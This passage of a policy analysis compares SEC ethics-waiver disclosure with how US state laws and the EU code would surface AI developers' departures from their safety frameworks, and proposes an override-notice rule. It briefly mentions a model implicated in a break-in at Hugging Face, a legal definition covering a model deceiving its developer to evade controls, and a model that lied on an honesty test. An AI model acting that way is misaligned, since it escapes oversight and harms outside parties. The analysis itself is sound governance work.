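A second accusation followed in July, after the break-in at Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that Calvin and the Midas Project's founder thought the model involved had met the framework's definition of Critical cybersecurity capability. If they were right, the framework's rule on halting development already applied. SB 53 would not have obliged OpenAI to tell the public if it continued development, and no report on the model was due because it was not on the market.

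The break-in also fell outside the disclosure rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites Politico. This is probably because of how the law defines a "critical safety incident". Three of the four kinds involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. An intrusion into another company's systems that injures nobody will rarely meet this definition.

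OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway. In August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for attacks on other companies' confidential information. The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and it was unclear whether the change could pass in time. The request concerned incidents, so even if it had been adopted in full, a developer could still have kept an override private as long as no incident occurred.

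California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The investigation is separate from the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint.

### New York from January 2027

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in March 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its main duties closely follow California's. A large developer must publish a framework and comply with it, publish material changes with a justification within 30 days, and avoid misleading statements about compliance. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and private citizens cannot sue under the Act.

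New York also requires large developers to file a "disclosure statement". The statement lists the company's names, addresses, larger owners and contacts, but nothing about how the company applies its framework. The Act has no whistleblower section like California's.

The Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules and may consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. The office could therefore try to require a public notice of each override without a new law, although a developer might argue that this went beyond the power the legislature had granted. The department has long regulated cybersecurity, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) suggests it may seek a similar leading role in AI.

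The law firm also warns that both states' laws could conflict with a federal executive order. President Trump has directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that interfere with a "minimally burdensome national standard".

### Illinois and its auditors

Illinois adopted the third of these laws, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), in July 2026. The act repeats most of the California text, and its duty to publish and follow a framework begins on January 1, 2028. Illinois was also the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

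Each year a large developer must hire an outside auditor to check whether it has complied with the Act's requirements on frameworks and reporting. These include the duty to follow its own framework, so an override counts as a deviation even if the company never changed the text. The auditor must describe and explain every material deviation, including its rationale, and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

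The SEC's rule relies on the company to report itself, but Illinois requires an outside auditor to look for departures. The auditor can see unredacted documents, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. However, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read documents at the developer's offices. The developer can also redact the report for reasons such as trade secrets and security, and the state receives the redacted version too.

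The notice would arrive late. If a developer skips a required safeguard in February 2028, hires its auditor in November and receives the report in January 2029, the public may not learn of the override until February 2029. By then the developer may have replaced the model. An auditor might also miss the departure, especially if the decision left no record, or conclude that it was not material.

A framework could still include a clause that lets the chief executive accept a missing safeguard, in which case the auditor may find no deviation to report. But the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including the powers of the senior staff responsible for them. A good auditor could describe in that assessment how often the chief executive had used the clause, though the Act does not specifically require this.

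Latham & Watkins, a law firm, reports that the Illinois law carries the same penalties as New York's, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce it.

### What goes to the public and what goes to a regulator

The three states have similar rules about who receives information. The public gets documents that developers prepare for publication, while reports about incidents and about risks inside the company go to officials, who must keep them largely confidential.

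| Information | California | New York, from 2027 | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Public | Public | Public, from 2028 |
| Material change and its justification | Public, within 30 days | Public, within 30 days | Public, within 30 days |
| Risk assessments for a new model | Public in summary, by release | Public in summary, by release | Public in summary, by release |
| Risks from the developer's own use of its models | Emergency services office, normally every three months | Financial services department, normally every three months | Emergency management agency, normally every three months |
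| Critical safety incident | Emergency services office, within 15 days | Financial services department, within 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general, within 72 hours |
| Audit of compliance | None | None | Public with redactions, from 2028 |
| Override without a change of text | No specific notice | No specific notice | Through the audit, if material |

An override during development would mostly fall on the confidential side of this division. A developer might mention the override when summarizing the risks of internal use, but the laws require a summary of the risk assessment, not a list of rules the company has broken. A regulator could read that a risk was low without learning that a required safeguard was missing.

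### The European code and the White House accord

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives its regulator more information. Developers sign the code voluntarily to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, covers the most capable models. Signatories must give the European Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework. They must also send an unredacted copy of each update within five business days, with a log of what changed and why.

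The chapter also requires signatories to assess, at least once a year, how well they have followed their frameworks and to record any non-adherence and the reasons for it. The AI Act gives the Commission power to request documents, so it could ask to see this record. The public has no such right, and signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may leave out sensitive details.

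The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and creates no legal duty. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it on September 29, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, which could help a company notice its own overrides. The auditor resembles the one that Illinois will require. The state laws would not enforce these promises unless a developer wrote them into its framework.

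### Which departures does each law reach?

Amendment is the route these laws cover best. California and New York require developers to publish amendments with reasons, Illinois will do so from 2028, and under the EU code developers send the full text to the regulator. A waiver breaks the law in all three states, but only Illinois provides a regular way for the public to learn of it. Staying silent after a breach is just as illegal and much harder to detect. None of the laws requires notice when a developer uses an approval clause in its own framework. The White House accord does not legally cover any of these four routes.

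| Route | California and New York | Illinois, from 2028 | EU code, for signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | Illegal; no notice required | Illegal; the audit report should describe it if material | The developer records it in its own yearly assessment |
| Approval under the framework | Legal; no notice required | Legal; the auditor may mention it when assessing internal controls | No specific notice |
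| Amendment | Public notice with reasons within 30 days | Public notice with reasons within 30 days | Regulator receives it with reasons within five business days |
| Silence after a breach | Illegal; no notice required | Illegal; the audit may find it | The yearly assessment should record it if the developer notices |

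## Which lessons of the ethics-waiver rule carry over to AI safety overrides?

The clearest lesson is about definitions. The ethics-waiver rule depends on the word "waiver", which a company can avoid by drafting its code differently, and an AI rule that copied the word would probably fail in the same way. A duty to disclose overrides could work better if it covered every way a developer can proceed without a required safeguard, and if someone outside the company could check the notices and act on them. The most serious argument against even this broader duty is that it might lead developers to write weaker frameworks.

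### Has anyone proposed this?

No published comparison of ethics-code waivers with AI safety overrides has been found, so this one appears to be new and untested by critics.

*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026), a preprint, argues that AI companies report on themselves under the conditions that led to the accounting scandals of 2002. It adapts what it considers the core of the Act, which is personal certification, independent audits, an oversight body and internal controls, but not Section 406. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding AI to companies' existing SEC reports, following the SEC's 2023 rule on cybersecurity incidents. Its examples of reportable events include major outages and systematic model failures, so an override that caused no failure would probably go unreported.

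The closest proposal is in *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which calls for developers to list every material change to a commitment in their safety frameworks and say whether the change strengthens or weakens it. This would cover amendments but not waivers, approvals or silence after a breach.

Two draft laws come close to requiring disclosure of overrides. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would make developers certify publicly that they comply with their own frameworks. A developer that had overridden a requirement could not honestly sign, but it would have no duty to explain why. The policy analyst Dean Ball's draft *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* would require a public archive of old versions and a dated log of changes with reasons for the documents that describe how a chatbot should behave, but not for safety frameworks.

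### Where the cases differ

An ethics waiver benefits one officer, often at the company's expense, so the other directors have a reason to examine it. An override benefits the whole company by bringing in revenue sooner or keeping research on schedule, so the directors who might review it gain along with the chief executive. Approval by disinterested directors, on which corporate law relies, is therefore a weaker safeguard for overrides, and the case for telling outsiders is stronger. Some overrides are also easier to defend than a conflict of interest. Releasing a model early may help customers find and fix security holes, while awarding a contract to the finance chief's sister benefits few people outside the company.

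A shareholder who dislikes a waiver can sell her shares, but someone who might die in an attack planned with an AI model has no such option and may never have used the model. The public therefore has a stronger claim to know about overrides than shareholders have to know about waivers, but fewer ways to act on what it learns. Unless customers leave or officials step in, publicity alone will probably restrain overrides less than the NYSE hoped it would restrain waivers.

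Criminals gain nothing from reading about an officer's lease, but a thief who reads that a developer has not finished protecting a model against theft learns when to try stealing it. This is a good reason to withhold some details or publish them later, but a much weaker reason to conceal that an override took place.

Only about a dozen developers have published a framework, so a small office could read every override notice, and watchdog groups already check what they can. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a complaint by the Midas Project in September. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI committed to assigning each new model a risk tier for each of four dangers, including loss of control. The group found no such tiers in the reports on three releases, the last of which was Astra. OpenAI said it was "confident"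 that it complied with California's law. The complaint appeared within two weeks of Astra's release, but the first of the three releases dated from June. Such scrutiny makes a notice more embarrassing, which should deter some overrides and tempt developers to hide others.

The missing tiers were easy to spot because both the promise and the reports were public. Most safeguards leave no such public record. Some developers are private companies that file no proxy statement, and a listed developer's proxy statement covers deals with insiders but not security tests. Outsiders therefore have no second record against which to check a developer's own reports, which is a serious weakness in any rule that relies on self-reporting.

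Waivers and overrides also differ legally. A company may lawfully waive its ethics code if it reports the waiver, but an override already breaks the law in California, so a reporting rule would require developers to report their own offenses. If the fine is $1 million and the state discovers one in five unreported overrides, keeping quiet costs the developer $200,000 on average, while reporting costs the full $1 million. To make reporting cheaper, a legislature would have to raise the fine for unreported overrides above $5 million or cut the fine for reported ones below $200,000, and the fines would have to differ even more to offset the bad publicity from reporting. Anthropic's proposal would give companies 30 days to correct a violation. That might encourage developers to report overrides, but a developer could also use it to release a model four weeks early without being fined.

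### Define an override by its effect

To avoid another argument like the one over "waiver", a rule for AI should be based on what the developer did with the model, whatever the company calls its decision. One workable definition of an override is training, using or releasing a model without a test or safeguard that the developer's framework would have required if nobody had made an exception. If OpenAI's advisers found the safeguards for a new model too weak and the chief executive released it anyway, that would count as an override, even though OpenAI's framework allows it.

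To avoid too many trivial notices, the rule could require a developer to file immediately only when a model has reached, or may have reached, a capability threshold and the missing safeguard is relevant to the danger that threshold concerns. The developer could report lesser lapses, such as the evaluations that Anthropic once finished late, every three months.

Someone still has to decide what the framework would have required. If a developer promises only "appropriate" safeguards, the framework doesn't require any particular one. The test works only on precise frameworks, so it gives developers a reason to be vague.

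### Count approvals and reinterpretations

A short clause about the audit committee's approval removed the duty to disclose the contract with the finance chief's sister. A safety framework that lets the chief executive accept the remaining risk removes the duty to disclose an override in the same way, so that duty has to cover the use of such a clause.

A developer can also leave its safety framework unchanged but interpret it differently. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article by Gallagher based on the Midas Project's tracking, describes a case from August 2025. xAI had published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI explained that the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding.

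Gallagher's second case is less clear. In February 2026, Google released an updated version of its Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance." When asked whether it had published new evaluations, Google first said that the older model's evaluations applied, and later that it had run additional tests. Gallagher writes for a critic of these companies, and the companies might describe both cases differently.

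A rule could require a developer to file a notice whenever the plain wording of a framework appears to cover a model but the developer decides that it does not. xAI would clearly have had to file one.

Companies routinely interpret their own rules, and honest readers disagree about what those rules mean. OpenAI may have been right about GPT-5.3-Codex. A notice of this kind could quote the provision and state how the company reads it, without admitting a breach. That would take one paragraph and make it harder for the company to adopt another reading for the next model.

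The rule would still not cover a finding that a model has not reached the threshold, which is the most convenient decision for a developer. According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities," though he did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. If a developer wrongly makes this finding, the requirement never applies, so there is nothing to override. Only someone who can test the model independently would notice the error.

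### Publish the old wording beside the new

Zhu's study measures how much developers leave out when they describe their own amendments. It compares successive versions of frameworks, commitment by commitment, and then checks whether the developer's account of the revision disclosed each change. The eight revisions that came with some account contained 392 material changes. Developers did not mention 30% of these changes, and they mentioned another 34% only in general terms, for example by naming the type of commitment without saying what had happened to it.

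Over twelve revisions, developers weakened, removed or moved elsewhere 75% of the commitments that they materially changed. Readers could not have properly identified 70% of the weakenings from the developers' accounts, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. For example, Google DeepMind's framework once set a threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version dropped the number and compared progress only with "historical rates", but the announcement said that the company had "sharpened" its capability levels.

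These figures are less exact than they look. Zhu used models from Anthropic, one of the companies studied, for the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and no other person coded the changes independently. The models, all versions of Claude, often disagreed with the final codes about whether a company had announced a change fully or in part. The finding that weakenings predominate held up better when different models did the coding.

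California already requires companies to justify material changes to their frameworks, but a justification may not list what changed. Developers should therefore also publish a list of the material changes and a marked-up copy showing the old wording. Anthropic has published marked-up copies for five revisions of its policy, but not for the largest, the February 2026 rewrite that dropped the pledge to pause. Zhu counts 86 material changes in that revision, 58 of which Anthropic's account omitted or only partly described.

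Under the ethics-waiver rule, a company that reports an amendment to its ethics code need not say who is about to benefit. A similar rule for AI should also require a developer that amends its safety policy to name any model, released or in development, that the old wording would have held back.

Full disclosure of edits has a drawback while the science is young and frameworks need frequent revision. A developer that improves its framework four times a year would publish four lists of changes for critics to attack, while one that never updates an outdated framework would publish none. The lists still matter because readers can miss a weakened rule among the minor corrections in a marked-up copy.

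### Treat known inaction as an override

The implicit waiver is one of the SEC's better ideas, and an AI rule needs an equivalent for a developer that learns of a missing safeguard and does nothing about it. The SEC's version needs changes, because it sets no fixed time limit and counts only what executive officers know. At an AI developer, an engineer is more likely than an executive to notice that a monitoring system is off. An AI rule could instead give the developer ten business days to act, starting when any employee reports the problem through the company's internal channel or an outsider reports it publicly.

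The complaint about OpenAI's risk tiers was published on Monday, September 14, so the period would have ended on September 28. By then OpenAI would have had to publish either the tiers or a notice explaining why it believed it owed none.

A duty triggered by a report could make managers discourage reports to avoid learning of gaps. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) lists self-censorship by employees among the obstacles to outside reviews. The duty also would not cover a gap that nobody has noticed, such as the unmonitored model in the Hugging Face break-in. It would have to be paired with a duty to look for gaps, like the yearly self-assessment in the EU's code.

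### Name the decider, the reason, the safeguards and an end date

The SEC requires a company to name the officer who benefits from a waiver, because the officer's interest is the reason for concern. An override notice should instead name the person who decided to go ahead. Anthropic already proposes that each developer identify one officer responsible for its framework. The notice should also identify the missing safeguard, the protection standing in for it and the company's reason for not waiting. Most of the companies that disclosed waivers in 2007 volunteered their reasons, so asking for a reason would not be unusual.

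An end date matters more for a safety override than for an ethics waiver. When a board lets an officer sell shares during a blackout, the exception ends with the sale, but an override lasts as long as the model runs without the safeguard. If the notice gives an end date, the developer must by then report that the safeguard is in place, withdraw the model or file again. Outsiders can check this without access to the company.

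The notice should also come before the release, not four days after, just as investors in Davidson and Stevens's trust game saw the manager's choice before risking any money.

Stated reasons may become boilerplate, and even a detailed one can leave readers unsure of the motive. Anthropic explained its February rewrite at length, citing competition and the political climate. At the time, the Pentagon was pressing the company to roll back safeguards or lose a $200 million contract. *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026) could not establish whether the rewrite was related to that pressure. Others can test a stated reason later, but it should not count as proof of the motive.

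### File in one lasting public place

A company may remove a waiver notice from its website after a year, which is one reason nobody knows how many waivers companies have disclosed. Safety frameworks have similar problems. Zhu had to get fourteen files from the Internet Archive and could not find three known versions anywhere. Nine times, a developer had replaced a file with a changed one under the same address or version label, and two of these changes were material. Anthropic keeps a log of four versions of its separate compliance framework but has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers can't check the log against them.

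A public register run by a regulator would solve this, and New York has part of one. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, the state has opened a portal where large developers must register by January 1, 2027, and a new center at Binghamton University will help the state review their frameworks. The state could add override notices and old versions of the frameworks to the portal and make both public.

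Illinois and the EU might want registers of their own, and developers would object to filing the same notice in several places. A single agreed form would address most of that objection, but Congress could still override the register. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft federal bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure.

### Give someone a second source and the power to act

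If the developer were the only source of information about its overrides, a duty to give notice of them would depend on its honesty. Anthropic has begun an arrangement that could provide a second source. In October 2026 it gave six staff members of METR, a research organization, access to company hardware, office space and internal tools, according to *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (Neely, 2026). METR will publish its own risk assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can demand redactions only in categories fixed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. The METR team might notice an override that Anthropic had not announced. But Anthropic decides what belongs in the redaction categories, and it entered the arrangement voluntarily.

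Someone must also be able to act on a disclosure. In Church and Kuang's experiment, investors got the best advice when they knew about the conflict of interest and could fine the adviser. Under Anthropic's draft bill, registered evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Department of Commerce about an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, and the department could ask a federal judge to halt the model. Most overrides would pose much smaller risks. For those, a regulator that could demand documents, set a deadline for the missing safeguard and impose a fine would be more useful.

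Some people would rather give this job to a federally supervised industry body, modeled on the one that oversees stockbrokers. An article in Lawfare reports that Google and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both backed versions of that idea in mid-2026. Congress had passed none of the federal proposals when Tam reviewed them this autumn in *United States*.

Outsiders with deep access could leak what they see. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found third parties caused 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They also describe an Amazon Web Services insider who found a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access Capital One's stored data. They recommend vetting reviewers, logging what they read and keeping sensitive papers in supervised rooms. These measures would reduce the risk but not remove it, and a stolen AI model could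 do more harm than stolen bank records.

### An example: the model is ready and the monitoring is not

Suppose a developer's framework bars it from releasing a model with strong hacking abilities until its monitoring system can detect misuse within an hour. A new model has those abilities, and the system takes two days. The system will meet the standard on April 30, but a rival has just launched a similar product. On Monday, March 1, the chief executive decides to release the model on Thursday.

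Suppose a legislature has copied the SEC's rule, replacing "code of ethics" with "safety framework". The table compares the notice of this waiver under that rule with the notice that a rule built on the lessons above would require.

| | Rule copied from section 406 | Improved rule |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Friday, the day after release | Before release on Thursday |
| What departed from the framework | "A waiver of a deployment safeguard" | The misuse monitoring does not yet meet the required standard |
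| Who decided | Not required | The chief executive |
| Reason | Not required | A competitor's launch |
| Protection in the meantime | Not required | Only customers whose identity the company has checked may use the hacking features |
| End date | Not required | April 30 |
| Place | The company's website, for a year | A permanent public register |

The improved notice omits one fact an attacker would want, that detection takes two days. The developer would report this delay to the regulator and publish it once the monitoring works.

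Now suppose the framework lets the chief executive release a model early if he considers the remaining risk acceptable, and he does so. Because this approval follows the framework, the company publishes nothing under the copied rule. Under the improved rule, it files the same notice as before, because the required monitoring is still missing. It would also have to file if, instead of using this clause, he decided that the monitoring requirement applied only to models that can work on their own for days.

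The company could instead amend the framework on Monday so that it has to meet the standard within 90 days of release. The copied rule requires a notice by Friday that the company has changed the timing of a safeguard, but the notice doesn't have to mention the new model. Under the improved rule, the company publishes both wordings, lists the change as a weakening and names the model. It also files an override notice, because the rule measures a release against any wording that was in force in the previous six months. Without a time limit, a developer could never relax a requirement that had turned out to be pointless. But the limit also means that a developer that plans ahead could loosen the framework in August and release a model in March without owing an override notice.

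For the silence route, suppose everyone believes the monitoring works when the model goes on sale. On March 15 an engineer discovers that it does not cover business customers and tells a vice president, who does nothing. If the vice president is an executive officer, the copied rule treats this as an implicit waiver, but only after a reasonable time, so the company may still be "looking into it" in June. The improved rule gives the company until March 29 to fix the gap or file a notice. If the engineer tells nobody, neither rule produces a notice, and the gap will become known only if an outside evaluator looks at the monitoring records or a customer's misuse causes trouble.

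### The case against a disclosure duty

Manne's argument about ethics codes applies more strongly to safety frameworks, because the regulator depends on them more. A developer that misses three of its 40 exact requirements files three notices and gets three bad headlines, while a competitor that meets all five of its vague requirements gets none. The careful developer can avoid the headlines by making its framework as vague as its competitor's.

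Something like this may already have happened. Just before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for it. Gallagher calls that document much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. In her view, the law enforces only the vague document and not the detailed one. Anthropic presumably had other reasons to keep its legal duties narrow, and a duty to disclose overrides would add another.

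The usual answer is to set minimum standards for frameworks. ARI (2026), an AI policy advocacy group, wants federal standards for what a framework must contain, with independent checks on compliance. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill under which licensed evaluators would judge whether frameworks keep catastrophic risk within acceptable limits. According to Gallagher, Ball has argued that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher replies that legislators need not write them, since a private board of experts writes accounting standards under SEC oversight. No such board exists for AI, and the minimum standards would have to be fairly strict before developers stopped benefiting from vague frameworks.

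Notices could also help attackers and rivals. Attackers would learn which developer to try, and withholding details would only partly prevent this. A competitor's override notice could give OpenAI the evidence it needs to lower its own safeguards under its competitor clause. Homewood and colleagues expect published reviews to ease competitive pressure by showing that rivals keep their promises, but a register full of overrides could increase that pressure.

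Disclosure may make overrides seem normal. In the coin-jar experiment by Cain and colleagues, advisers exaggerated more after disclosing their conflict of interest. A chief executive who has filed a proper notice might likewise feel entitled to go ahead, and a regulator that accepts the notice without comment may appear to have given permission. A ban, which California nominally has, avoids giving that impression, but in practice it currently leaves the public with no notice.

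Standard disclosures would be an alternative that does not reward vague frameworks. Rodrigues and Stegemoller wanted companies to report deals with insiders whatever their ethics codes allowed. Similarly, AI developers would report a standard list of facts about each dangerous model, such as whether they monitor it for misuse, how well they protect it against theft and who outside the company has tested it. Loosening a framework would not change what they had to report. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) offers a starting point for models that only a developer's staff use. It weighs the benefits and risks of disclosing particular facts about capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance, and its disclosure framework is intended for confidential reports to regulators as well as public documents.

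Such a list would be simpler to enforce than an override notice, because nobody would have to interpret a framework first. Someone would still have to update it as the dangers changed. It also wouldn't identify broken promises. If a developer had promised outside testing for every model and skipped it for one, the list would show that the model lacked outside testing, but readers would have to find the promise themselves.
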